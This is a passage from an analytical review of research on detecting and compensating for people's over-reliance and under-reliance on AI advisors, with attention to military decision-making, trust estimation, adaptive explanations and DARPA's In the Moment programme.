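Ordinary chat histories are closer to what an advisor would have. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) used such histories in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that 668 ChatGPT users shared over 62,000 chats and that the model inferred their traits with up to 60 percent accuracy. If the model only had to choose between high and low, guessing would have been 50 percent accurate. Military logs would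 probably contain less personal material than these chats.

Better models may improve all these figures, but they can't strengthen the link between personality and reliance. Suppose a model's estimate of a trait correlates .5 with the true score, and the trait correlates .2 with reliance, which is generous given the experiments so far. If the text reveals nothing else about reliance, the estimate correlates .5 × .2 = .10 with reliance, and the advisor places 53 percent of officers in the correct half. Perfect knowledge of the trait would raise that only to 56 percent.

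### What a log of decisions can show

An advisor's log gives more direct evidence. If the advisor's accuracy is known, the number of recommendations an operator accepts can set a minimum for over-reliance or under-reliance. Operator A in the earlier example accepted 90 of 100 recommendations from an advisor that was right 80 times. At least 10 of the 90 must have been wrong, so A followed at least 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 50 percent or more. (The true rate was 70.) B accepted only 50, so B must have rejected at least 30 of the 80 right ones, an under-reliance rate of at least 37.5 percent. (The true rate was 40.)

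This method can detect both over-reliance and under-reliance without a personality test or planted errors. But it reveals nothing about someone who accepts exactly 80 recommendations. It also requires knowing the advisor's accuracy on the cases that the operator saw. If A got easy cases on which the advisor was right 90 times in 100, accepting 90 recommendations would not be evidence of over-reliance.

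An advisor can easily record response times, but they are hard to interpret. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment with alien patients, over-reliers averaged 26 to 36 seconds per puzzle in the second half, depending on the form of assistance, while the others averaged 42 to 46. In a real workplace, an expert might also accept advice quickly because they saw at once that it was right.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for subtler signs of over-reliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They asked 77 people to rank survival equipment, summarize an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot designed to make errors. People who kept more of the errors in their trip plans copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer did so one to three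 times a minute and sometimes edited what they pasted. They also tended to read the task before consulting the chatbot.

Questioning the advisor's answer is a sign that would be easy to misread. Some people in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then adopted it anyway. One wrote that after discussing their disagreement with the chatbot, "it convinced me." An advisor that took such questions as scepticism might give these people more reasons to agree, when they were already too easy to persuade.

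Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. Four of their five patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks, so an advisor might need to look for different signs in each kind of work. They also warn that deadlines, low motivation and lack of expertise can produce the same behaviour as over-reliance.

Another limitation of conversation logs is that they record what people say next but mostly not what they believe or later decide (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026). For example, an officer may thank the advisor for a route and then send the convoy another way.

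### Asking the operator

Asking people how much they trust a particular system works better than asking about their personality. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of .425 between trust and following AI advice. At that strength, using trust to predict whether someone is in the half that follows advice more or the half that follows it less would be right for 64 percent of people. Participants who trusted the AI less also made more use of the underlying evidence (r = −.29), so whether an officer opens the sources could be another clue. But both correlations concern how people used the AI's output, without separating good advice from bad.

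Srinivasan and Thomason report far higher correlations, from .80 to .95, between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer. They grouped decisions by the person's latest trust rating and compared the groups' averages. Averaging removes most of the variation that makes a single decision hard to predict, so the formula above doesn't apply to these correlations.

Pilots can report their trust while they work. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tested 14 military pilots and 14 novices in an F-16 simulator. On each of four missions, participants directed uncrewed aircraft whose combined sensors gave a confidence score for whether each of five possible targets was real or a decoy. Participants could rate their trust from 1 to 5 at any time on a cockpit tablet, which blinked if they had not done so for 45 seconds.

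The trust ratings averaged 3.8 on missions where the system's recommendations were good or started well, and 2.4 where they were bad or started badly. When accuracy changed partway through a mission, trust did not change significantly. The ratings also had no significant relationship with how often people followed recommendations or how accurately they identified targets.

A questionnaire after each mission did better, correlating .48 with following recommendations. But this doesn't show that we can use it to distinguish trusting pilots from sceptical ones. The same pilots flew missions with good and bad recommendations, and better recommendations would increase both trust and compliance even if all the pilots were alike.

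### Estimating trust without asking

Frequent trust ratings interrupt work, and officers may stop giving honest ones if they know that a low rating will bring more argument from the advisor. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They used 45 sessions of 30 decisions each to set up five estimators, which they then tested on another 30 sessions.

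The simplest estimator was the AI's accuracy over the last five decisions. Another compared the AI's accuracy so far with the person's own. A third kept a running score that started at 0 and moved part of the way towards +1 whenever the AI was right and towards −1 whenever it was wrong. If the score moves 30 percent of the way each time, two right answers take it to 0.30 and then 0.51, and a wrong answer then drops it to 0.06. A fourth gave more weight to answers for which the AI had expressed more confidence. The last was a regression model that predicted how trust would change after each decision.

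On the test sessions, the estimates correlated between .25 and .51 with the trust that people reported. But the advisor needed to detect moments of very high or very low trust, and no estimator scored above 0.5 on F1 for this task. F1 combines the share of such moments that an estimator catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. An estimator that caught half the moments of low trust and was right in half of its detections would score 0.5.

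Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that such surface features are not enough. One likely reason is that several of the estimators use only what a person has seen the AI do. The running score, for example, starts everyone at 0, so two people who have seen the AI be right and wrong in the same order get the same estimate, even if one of them distrusts all machines. The estimators also require feedback after each decision on whether the AI was right, which a military advisor often won't have.

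Physical signals might help identify who is prone to over-rely or under-rely, but there is little evidence for this. Scielzo and Lin also gave participants a wrist sensor, but the simulator's metal shell disrupted its wireless connection, and only the pilots' heart-rate data was usable. Their heart rates in the 30 seconds before and after learning whether a decision had been right differed significantly from those in the rest of the mission, but only by about 7 percent of a standard deviation. This shows at most that the pilots reacted to the news, not how much they trusted the system.

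Gaze is more promising in principle, because it can show whether a pilot looked at the raw sensor data before accepting a recommendation. Scielzo and Lin describe DARPA's Air Combat Evolution, a US military research programme that assessed trust partly through eye tracking, and a preliminary model by Gibbs and colleagues that classified trust from gaze. That model learned from people's own trust ratings, so even if it reproduced them perfectly, researchers would still need to show that the ratings predict reliance.

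### Two wrong answers in six minutes

Swaroop and colleagues planted errors to measure over-reliance directly. In their first experiment, which had 147 participants, each alien patient came with a list of symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant had to prescribe one medicine. One clock counted down the 20-minute shift, and another suggested a minute per patient. The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent of the time. Participants didn't learn during the shift whether their answers were right.

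In the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe question, starting with the third. The researchers randomly assigned participants to easy or hard probes, and to seeing the AI's advice on them before or after giving a first answer. They wanted to predict from the probes which participants were in the half of the sample labelled over-reliers.

Easy probes separated the two groups better than hard ones. The researchers had expected this, because most people rely on an AI when a puzzle is hard, but only an over-relier accepts a wrong answer that is easy to check. After two probes, which took about six minutes, a statistical model put 92 percent of people in the correct group. Like the personality scores, response time and overall reliance on the AI did not improve the model's accuracy. By the earlier formula, a trait would need a correlation of about .97 with reliance to classify people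 as accurately.

The 92 percent figure is probably too high, because the probes seem to count towards the label they are used to predict. The paper's introduction describes this label as over-reliance on "subsequent trials", but its methods section defines it by all questions in the first half of the session, including the probes.

The overlap could matter a great deal. At the pace people worked, the first half would have contained about 14 puzzles, of which roughly three were probes and perhaps three others came with wrong or inferior advice. The two probes used for the prediction would then be about a third of the evidence behind the label. If people had no lasting tendency and had a 50 percent chance of following each of six pieces of bad advice, the first two would still predict which half a person ended up in 66 percent of the time. That may be a fairer baseline than 50 percent. The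 real result is well above it, so the probes probably do detect something beyond the overlap.

The 92 percent figure also seems to come from only one of the four probe types, the easy probes in which participants got advice after giving a first answer. About a quarter of the participants, some 37 people, saw these. With a group that small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 97 percent. The researchers mention no test on people whose data had not gone into the model, though this probably made little difference because the model used only two probes as input.

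The label is rather harsh, because accepting an inferior medicine counts as over-reliance even though the medicine worked and accepting it saved time. In the second half of the session, even the people classed as not over-relying accepted inferior recommendations 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for wrong ones. The researchers also split the sample in the middle, so half the participants had to be classed as over-reliers however careful everyone was.

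These results come from one 20-minute session on one kind of puzzle, and nobody retested the participants the next day or on a different task. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes trust and reliance as changing as people experience an AI's successes and failures. A classification made in training might therefore be out of date after a month in a headquarters.

### False alarms and recognizable probes

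Even if over-reliance is stable, two probes measure it only roughly. Suppose that in a staff of 100, 10 over-reliers each follow 70 percent of wrong recommendations, the other 90 each follow 10 percent, and everyone responds to probes as they would to any other wrong advice. If the advisor flags anyone who follows at least one of two probes, it will flag about 9 of the over-reliers and 17 of the careful operators, so nearly two-thirds of the people it flags will be careful ones. If it flags only those who follow both, it will wrongly flag about one person but miss about half the over-reliers.

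More probes help. With five probes and a threshold of three, the advisor would catch about 8 of the 10 over-reliers and wrongly flag about one other person. But the advisor would have to give every officer five pieces of wrong advice, which takes time in training. In live operations, someone would have to stop each error before anybody acted on it.

*Tailored to you* (2026) gets more information from a single task. Participants had to propose alternate uses for something, and the AI offered them ten plausible suggestions and ten impossible ones. Each person's score, from 0 to 10, was the number of impossible suggestions they copied. A military version might hide several errors in one draft plan.

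Operators may also learn to spot probes. Participants in the alien experiment didn't know which puzzles were probes, but Swaroop and colleagues note that doctors would recognize a fake patient. Officers might recognize a unit that doesn't exist or an aircraft missing from the day's flight schedule, and they could warn each other. If A recognized and rejected half the probes, A would follow only 35 percent of all probes, and the chance of A following both probes in a set of two would fall from 49 to 12 percent. The advisor would then class A as careful, although A still followed 70 percent of the advisor's real mistakes. Reliance drills would have the same weakness if staff could tell when a drill was under way.

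### The missing test for sceptics

Swaroop and colleagues did not test a probe for under-reliance, which is harder to design than one for over-reliance. Under the definition in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a case can reveal under-reliance only if the person's first decision is wrong and the AI's advice is right. A designer can control whether the advice is right, but can't ensure that the officer's first decision is wrong.

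If an officer gets 70 percent of cases right unaided, only 30 percent of correct recommendations can reveal under-reliance, so it would take about seven of them to get two useful cases. The easy questions that worked best for detecting over-reliance are therefore poor for detecting under-reliance. Harder cases would produce more first errors, but an officer who can't check the advice may have good reason to reject it.

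A test for sceptics doesn't require planted errors, because it uses correct advice. An advisor could review real cases once their outcomes were known and count the correct recommendations an officer had rejected. This would be practical for weather forecasts or delivery times, where the outcome is known within days, but much less so for judgments about an enemy's intentions.

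## Does compensating for over-reliance and under-reliance improve decisions?

Researchers have tested all three versions of compensation. Adapting advice to people's current trust improved the decisions of lay people and doctors in small experiments. Adapting it to measured over-reliance helped the people who over-relied, but did not significantly raise the average across all participants. A system that took account of need for cognition also raised accuracy, but seemingly mostly by hiding wrong advice from the AI, and nobody has shown that knowing people's need for cognition made any difference.

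### Adapting to trust from one decision to the next

Srinivasan and Thomason gave lay people science questions with two possible answers, and gave doctors descriptions of patients with four possible diagnoses. For each of 30 cases, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and rated their trust. Unaided, the lay people were right 67 percent of the time and the doctors 74 percent. The researchers simulated the AI to control its accuracy. One version gave well-calibrated confidence scores and was right 71 percent of the time. Another, which only lay people saw, overstated its confidence and was right 64 percent of the time. The researchers tested each form of assistance on 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

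People made mistakes most often when their trust in the AI was very low or very high. The researchers tried to offset this with explanations written by GPT-4o. When a person's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added three or four sentences supporting its answer. Compared with no explanation, this reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13 to 31 percent, depending on the task, and raised accuracy by 10 to 19 percent. When the rating was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons its answer might be wrong, which reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent and raised accuracy by 8 to 20 percent. The sum of the two error rates fell by up to 38 percent. People who got supporting explanations when their trust was low and opposing ones when it was high did better overall than people who got only one kind.

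Showing everyone the same kind of explanation all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made doctors less accurate than no explanations did. With the well-calibrated AI, these explanations also increased lay people's under-reliance when trust was low, perhaps because people had already read many persuasive arguments for wrong answers. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and with the overconfident AI they made trusting people do worse than no explanation did.

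This is the best evidence that adapting to the person can work better than uniform advice, but it has gaps. The researchers report significance tests only for comparisons with no explanation, not with constant explanations. They also did not test showing everyone the reasons for and against each answer together, which may be the strongest uniform alternative.

The test of forced pauses, which involved only lay people, has a similar gap. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding reduced over-reliance when trust was high, but no group had to wait on every question, which might have worked just as well. People shown supporting explanations also could not decide until 15 seconds after the advice appeared, so some of the explanations' benefit may have come from the delay.

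The researchers repeated the science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The model worked through each question ten times. Its most common answer became the recommendation, and the share of runs that agreed became its confidence. At low trust, people also saw the reasoning from a run that supported the recommendation. At high trust, they saw the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, if there was one. With 30 people in each group, the results at moments of extreme trust were:

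| | Same advice throughout | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These figures cover only questions where the person's first answer differed from the model's. If a person and an AI are each right on 70 percent of two-option questions and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42 percent of them. A gain of 9.4 points on those questions then amounts to about 4 points across all questions answered at such moments, and less across a whole session.

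The method is practical because it requires only the trust rating, not knowledge of whether the recommendation is right. But the results concern passing moments of high or low trust, not lasting habits. An officer whose trust never fell below 9 would see a counter-explanation with every recommendation, and constant counter-explanations worked poorly. The researchers suspect that people stop reading them closely.

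### Adapting to a measured habit

Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 526 people, to test whether an advisor should treat over-reliers differently. Participants saw a random mix of assistance for about the first six minutes, until they had answered the two probe questions. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of four designs.

The personalised design gave over-reliers a recommendation only when the AI was certain. Everyone else got a recommendation on every puzzle. They usually saw it at the start, but if the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain, they saw it after giving a first answer. The swapped design gave each group the assistance meant for the other. A third design showed the recommendation at the start of every puzzle, as most real systems do, and the fourth continued the random mixture.

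A person scored 1 for choosing the best medicine, 0.5 for an inferior one that worked, and 0 for a wrong one. The AI's own recommendations scored about 0.70 on average. The table shows people's average score minus the AI's.

| Design | Over-reliers | Others | Everyone | Seconds per puzzle (others) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 | 50.6 |
| Swapped | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 | 39.8 |
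| Recommendation first | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 | 43.5 |
| Random mixture | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 | 48.6 |

Over-reliers did significantly better with the personalised design than with any other. They scored 0.06 higher than under the usual practice of showing the recommendation first, and they scored above the AI instead of below it. Beating the AI was easier than it sounds, though, because the AI withheld its advice only when its recommendation was wrong and would have scored zero. People therefore outscored it on any of those puzzles they solved themselves.

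Across all participants, the personalised design did no better than showing the recommendation first. Both averaged 0.04 above the AI, and the differences among the four designs were not significant (p = .11). If compensation must beat the best single form of advice, this experiment doesn't support it.

The table suggests a better uniform design, in which everyone gets a recommendation only when the AI is certain. Over-reliers in the personalised group and the others in the swapped group had this assistance, so combining their results shows roughly what would have happened if everyone had received it. About 45 percent of participants were over-reliers, so the average would have been 0.45 × 0.03 + 0.55 × 0.08, or about 0.06 above the AI. That is slightly more than the personalised design achieved, though the difference could easily be chance. People would also have taken about 37 seconds per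 puzzle instead of 42. Identifying over-reliers may therefore be unnecessary when an AI can detect its own errors.

### Side effects on people who did not need correcting

Personalisation did not help the people who were not over-reliers. With it, they took significantly longer per puzzle than with the swapped design or with the recommendation first, but not significantly longer than with the random mixture. They also followed wrong recommendations 41 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent under the random mixture.

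Swaroop and colleagues think people learned how to use the AI from the assistance they saw early on. The random mixture sometimes gave no advice and sometimes gave it only after the person had made a first answer. Most people who started with this mixture learned to check recommendations. They rejected those that were wrong and accepted those that worked, without looking for something better. With the personalised design, some people checked recommendations, some accepted nearly all of them, and some ignored the AI, which slowed them down. In the team's first experiment, participants had ten minutes of the random mixture before their assistance changed, and they kept checking recommendations whichever design they got next.

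This analysis was exploratory, so its result needs to be tested again. If the result holds, an advisor that adapts quickly could lead careful people into bad habits before they have learned how to use it. An armed force could reduce this risk by giving every new operator a period of varied assistance, whether or not the advisor adapts later. It would need to choose the mix carefully, because over-reliers had their worst scores with varied assistance.

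In the experiment, careful people who received the assistance meant for over-reliers did well, worked fastest and rated the AI more helpful than any other group did. Over-reliers who received the assistance meant for careful people scored 0.06 lower than they would have with their own. With these designs, failing to identify an over-relier was therefore worse than mistaking a careful person for one. That might not hold for an advisor that sometimes withheld good advice.

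### Adapting to need for cognition

The trait-based system chose whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, both only on request, or no help. People used it to pick the better of two exercise programmes for a fictitious person, such as yoga and Pilates rather than running and rope skipping for someone who wanted to become more flexible. The fullest account is *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues.

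The system based its choice on five pieces of information:

- whether the person was high or low in need for cognition
- whether they had done well on three opening questions without help
- which of four considerations (intensity, goal, safety or medical condition) decided the question
- whether they had done well so far on questions of that kind
- whether the AI's recommendation was right

This makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 possible situations. To learn which display worked best in each, the system used records from 142 people who had seen the displays more or less at random. The learning method, called Q-learning, keeps a score Q for every display in every situation. In the version that aimed at accuracy, each recorded decision changed the score as follows:

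Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

r is 1 if the person answered correctly and 0 if not, and α is a small number that sets how far the score moves. Q therefore settles near the share of answers people got right with that display in that situation. The system then always used the display with the highest score. Another version was designed to help people learn, so it gave credit to displays that came before correct answers on later questions they answered without help.

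In the part of the study that varied the displays, 142 people each answered 24 questions, making 3,408 decisions. Spread over 64 situations and four displays, this is about 13 decisions for each score. The AI was wrong in only a quarter of cases, so scores for those situations rested on fewer than seven decisions each. The system had enough data to learn that wrong advice hurts, but very little to learn how to treat different people.

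Buçinca and colleagues then tested the system on 316 new people, and later on another 964. They compared it with an AI that always gave a recommendation and an explanation. Accuracy was as follows:

| | First experiment, high need for cognition | First experiment, low | Second experiment, high | Second experiment, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive system | 75% | 70% | 75% | 77% |
| Recommendation and explanation every time | 67% | 65% | 69% | 67% |
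| AI alone | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |

The adaptive system significantly improved accuracy in all four comparisons, by 5 to 10 points. The improvement held up in the second experiment, which repeated the test on a larger group, and there the system also beat explanations alone and randomly chosen displays. In each experiment, one group also did significantly better than the AI alone: people high in need for cognition in the first, and people low in it in the second.

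None of this shows that the trait mattered. To check, the researchers randomly reassigned the labels "high" and "low" among the 142 people and retrained the system, repeating this 1,000 times. In about 10 percent of these runs, the displays chosen for the two groups differed more than they had with the real labels (p = .10). For accuracy, the system mostly learned the same rule for everyone: give full advice when the AI was right and little or none when it was wrong.

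The main difference was that, when the AI was wrong, the system sometimes gave people low in need for cognition advice only if they asked. They asked just 21 percent of the time, so this was much like giving them no help. People high in the trait asked 52 percent of the time.

Neither experiment directly tested how need for cognition affects accuracy, so the effect remains unknown. A direct test would have given some people an adaptive system that ignored the trait, or one built for the opposite group.

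Need for cognition mattered more when the goal was to teach people. The system then chose different displays for people high and low in the trait (p = .002), and more often gave the low group an explanation without an answer. That group learned more than similar people using the accuracy version in the first experiment, but not in the second. Adapting to this trait might therefore suit a training course better than a live operation, but the evidence is weak even for training.

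### How much depends on knowing when the advice is wrong

Harvard SEAS says the trait-based system accounts for the AI's confidence. In the experiments, this "confidence" was whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. It probably explains most of the gain.

In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition were right about 59 percent of the time without help. When the AI gave a wrong recommendation with an explanation, participants were right only about 37 percent of the time. The AI was wrong on 6 of 21 questions, so withholding its advice on those would raise accuracy by about

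(0.59 − 0.37) × 6/21 = 0.06, or 6 points.

The actual gains in that experiment were 8 and 5 points.

A real advisor knows only that it may be wrong. To score 67 percent overall while getting 37 percent right after wrong advice, people must have been right about 79 percent of the time after right advice. If the AI's recommendation has probability c of being right, showing it gives an expected accuracy of

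0.79c + 0.37(1 − c).

This is higher than the unaided 59 percent whenever c is above about 0.52, so an AI with 60 percent confidence in its answer should still have given it to these people.

A complete over-relier follows every recommendation and so would be right with probability c. The advisor should withhold advice from this person when c is below 59 percent. With these numbers, knowing that someone is a complete over-relier would change the advisor's decision only when its confidence was between 52 and 59 percent. Knowing how good the person is at the task can matter more. If an over-relier would be right 80 percent of the time alone, the advisor should withhold any recommendation it is less than 80 percent sure of.

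The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different groups and assumes that people respond to advice the same way whatever the AI's confidence. But it suggests that some of the effort spent identifying an operator's tendencies might be better spent measuring the operator's skill and improving the AI's confidence estimates. Bhatt and colleagues also looked at skill, using simulations to work out which profiles of expertise make choosing support for each person better than applying a single policy to the whole population.

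### When the advisor is much better than the operator

The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments were slightly more accurate than their AI, so those who ignored it entirely would have lost no accuracy on average. It is no longer safe to assume that doctors are more accurate than AI. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science*, in which the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83 percent of the time and physicians with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

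Suppose an AI would diagnose 83 of 100 very hard cases correctly, and a physician working alone would diagnose 36 correctly. However their errors overlapped, the AI would be right and the physician wrong in at least 83 − 36 = 47 cases, and the physician would be right and the AI wrong in at most 17. If their errors were independent, the numbers would be about 53 and 6. The physician would therefore miss far more correct diagnoses by ignoring all of the AI's advice than by following all of it.

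Suppose compensation worked as well here as in the test with LLaMA, cutting under-reliance by 21 percentage points and over-reliance by 14. A physician who distrusted the AI throughout would gain about 11 correct diagnoses (21 percent of 53). One who trusted it throughout would gain less than one (14 percent of 6). That gain would disappear if the counter-explanations also led the trusting physician to reject 2 percent of the 53 recommendations that would have corrected a mistake.

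As advisors improve, more of the benefit of compensation comes from persuading sceptics, which is the riskier of the two corrections. Srinivasan and Thomason recognize that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the person. A rule that treats every trust rating above 8 as too high would need a different threshold for such an AI, and perhaps for each kind of case.

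Microsoft's figures compare physicians with an AI, so they do not show how physicians would respond to its advice. An AI with a high average score can also do badly on particular kinds of case, and an enemy would have strong reason to create them. Some errors also do more harm than others. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company selling an advisor to clinicians may worry more about over-reliance because it could be liable for the result. They suggest giving each error an explicit weight, which an advisor could use to decide when to intervene. Setting these weights for a military advisor would require someone to decide how many missed threats are as bad as one airliner shot down.

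Strong advisors can also help people without correcting their individual habits. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. The AI played much better than they did, but the system limited the actions they could choose from instead of recommending one. A learning algorithm used the average score to set how much choice to leave them. People using the system did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and more than 2 percent better than the AI. A planning tool could similarly rule out the worst convoy routes and let the officer choose among the rest, although this would fail badly if it ruled out the only safe one.

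### From online experiments to a headquarters

None of these experiments involved military staff or a decision with serious consequences. Most participants were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks online. The doctors also came from a recruitment website, and the researchers excluded those who scored near chance in case they had lied about their qualifications. Real professionals may be better at spotting bad advice but also more likely to reject good advice.

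The evidence on sceptics is especially limited. Only Srinivasan and Thomason tested a correction for under-reliance, in groups of 20 or 30 people. Splitting the results by trust level left fewer decisions to compare, and some of these came from the same few people. The explanations may also have changed how often trust fell below 5, so the low-trust moments in the two groups may not have been fully alike.

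All the sessions were short, so they can't show whether the benefits last. An officer who used an advisor for months might notice that it gave reasons for doubt whenever they reported high trust, and might start ignoring them or reporting lower trust. The experiments also didn't include a second person who received the first person's decision, as in a chain of command.

The participants who rated their trust also learned the correct answer after every decision, an advantage few officers have. This feedback gave them a reason to raise or lower their trust, which made their ratings informative. The other two systems gave no feedback during the task, but they still depended on known answers. Swaroop and colleagues needed them for the probe questions, and Buçinca and colleagues needed them to train the system and to tell it when the AI was wrong. When an officer must judge what an enemy commander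 intends, there may be no known answer for any of these purposes.

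## What adaptation can mean when no answer is known to be correct

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which advice was wrong. Some military judgments can be checked later. For example, an air defence officer who accepts the label "hostile" can learn afterwards whether the aircraft was an airliner. But a commander deciding whether to answer a border raid with an air strike may never learn whether the advice was right. If the commander strikes and the fighting spreads or the raids stop, the same might have happened without the strike. Even two commanders who agreed on all the likely consequences could disagree about how many deaths to accept for a quieter border.

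The lack of a known correct answer is a problem for compensation, because the experiments that found benefits from it used questions with known answers. Some researchers have responded by calling for AI that helps with more of the decision than just the final choice. Others, funded by the US military, have tried to build AI that decides as its user would.

### Small worlds and large worlds

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply trust calibration to problems it does not suit. They use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, such as identifying an aircraft from a picture, people know the options and what each might lead to, and they either know the probabilities or could in principle find them out. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknowable. A commander deciding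 whether to escalate faces a large-world problem, because the commander can't list every way the enemy might respond, and the best option may not have occurred to anyone. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply expected utility theory to such problems.

Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI recommends the left path because, as it correctly says, that path is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to believe the AI about the distance. But distance may have been the wrong thing to ask about, and waiting for the fog to clear may have been better than taking either path.

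On this view, following advice is only one way to cope with uncertainty, along with rules, routines and small steps. A commander who ignores a recommendation to strike and instead moves one ship closer to see how the enemy reacts may have chosen a sensible strategy, but it would look like under-reliance in a log of accepted and rejected advice.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which AI could assist. In the border crisis, they might look like this:

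| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Which available option is best? | Strike the depot or hold fire |
| Strategy | How should the commander choose? | Decide now, wait for better intelligence or take a small reversible step |
| Structure | What are the goals, options and criteria? | Whether the aim is to punish this raid, prevent the next one or reassure an ally |

Most compensation has taken place at the first level, by changing how an advisor presents its answer. This does little to help a commander who is pursuing the wrong goal.

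Trust calibration also assumes that the standard for good advice stays fixed. But people often form their preferences while deciding, and an advisor can influence those preferences. After an hour with an advisor that talks mostly about deterrence, a commander who first wanted to avoid casualties may care more about deterrence and judge the advice accordingly.

Benk and Sokol admit that it is difficult to judge decisions by the process behind them. Most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning. Their argument is purely conceptual, and they report no experiment in which help with strategy or structure led to better decisions.

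### A stricter definition of reliance

Benk and Sokol also consider the objection that trust calibration only needs a better formal definition. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer one. They define an operator's reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = P(operator chooses the AI's answer | operator and AI first disagreed)

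One way to judge operators' reliance on an AI is to compare it with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both the operator's and the AI's answers, and always picks the one with the better expected payoff. Operators over-rely if their reliance level is above the ideal one and under-rely if it is below. Following a wrong recommendation is therefore not always over-reliance, since the recommendation may have had the better expected payoff.

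This approach separates two kinds of loss. Suppose an officer and an AI disagree about whether each of 100 aircraft is hostile, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right about 45 of the 50 aircraft seen in clear weather, but only 15 of the 50 seen in bad weather, so the officer is right about the other 35 in bad weather. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in clear weather and the officer in bad weather, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right.

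The officer follows the AI 70 times, regardless of the weather, and can expect to get 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 right. Someone who followed it equally often but picked the best 70 cases would follow it in all the clear-weather cases and 20 of the others, and get 45 + 6 + 21 = 72. The reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often, is 80 − 72 = 8. The discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases, is 72 − 54 = 18. (Guo and colleagues then divide both by 20, the gain from choosing case by case instead of always following the AI.)

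Compensation that only reduced this officer's reliance to the ideal level of 50 percent would lower the expected score from 54 to 50, because the officer still wouldn't know when the AI tends to fail. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment that used questions from the US law school admission test. People followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only a little. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance much more.

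All of these calculations require known answers and a payoff for each outcome. Benk and Sokol reply that the method works only once someone has settled what the decision problem is. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that experiments without such a framework can only describe behaviour, not judge it. Benk and Sokol object that this rules out the decisions of most interest. Yet both positions imply that nobody can show that a commander relies too much on AI when there is no standard for a good answer.

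An advisor could still measure the commander's level of reliance, which requires only the commander's first view, the recommendation and the final decision. It might find that a commander who initially favours restraint nearly always switches when the AI recommends force. The commander would probably want to know this, even though it doesn't prove that switching was a mistake.

### AI that decides as its user would

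The opposite response is to fit the AI to the commander's way of deciding. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has pursued this in a programme called In the Moment. When DARPA (2022) announced it, programme manager Matt Turek said that conventional ways of evaluating AI require people to agree on the right outcomes, which they don't in difficult situations. The programme therefore looks at whether an AI decides as a trusted person would. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes a score for this resemblance, called alignment, as a way to establish appropriate trust.

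The main test case for DARPA's *In the Moment* programme has been battlefield triage, deciding which of the wounded to treat first. According to its page, the programme aims to find out whether aligning an AI with individuals affects their willingness to delegate to it. The tests therefore provide more evidence about handing decisions to an AI than about taking its advice.

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes "key decision-maker attributes", which are stable traits that lead experts to make different choices in the same difficult situation. One, volume of life, is how strongly a medic prioritizes saving the most people. A medic who scores high might treat several moderately wounded soldiers before one who is critically wounded, while a medic who scores low might do the reverse. Another, quality of life, is how strongly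 a medic favours patients who are likely to function well afterwards.

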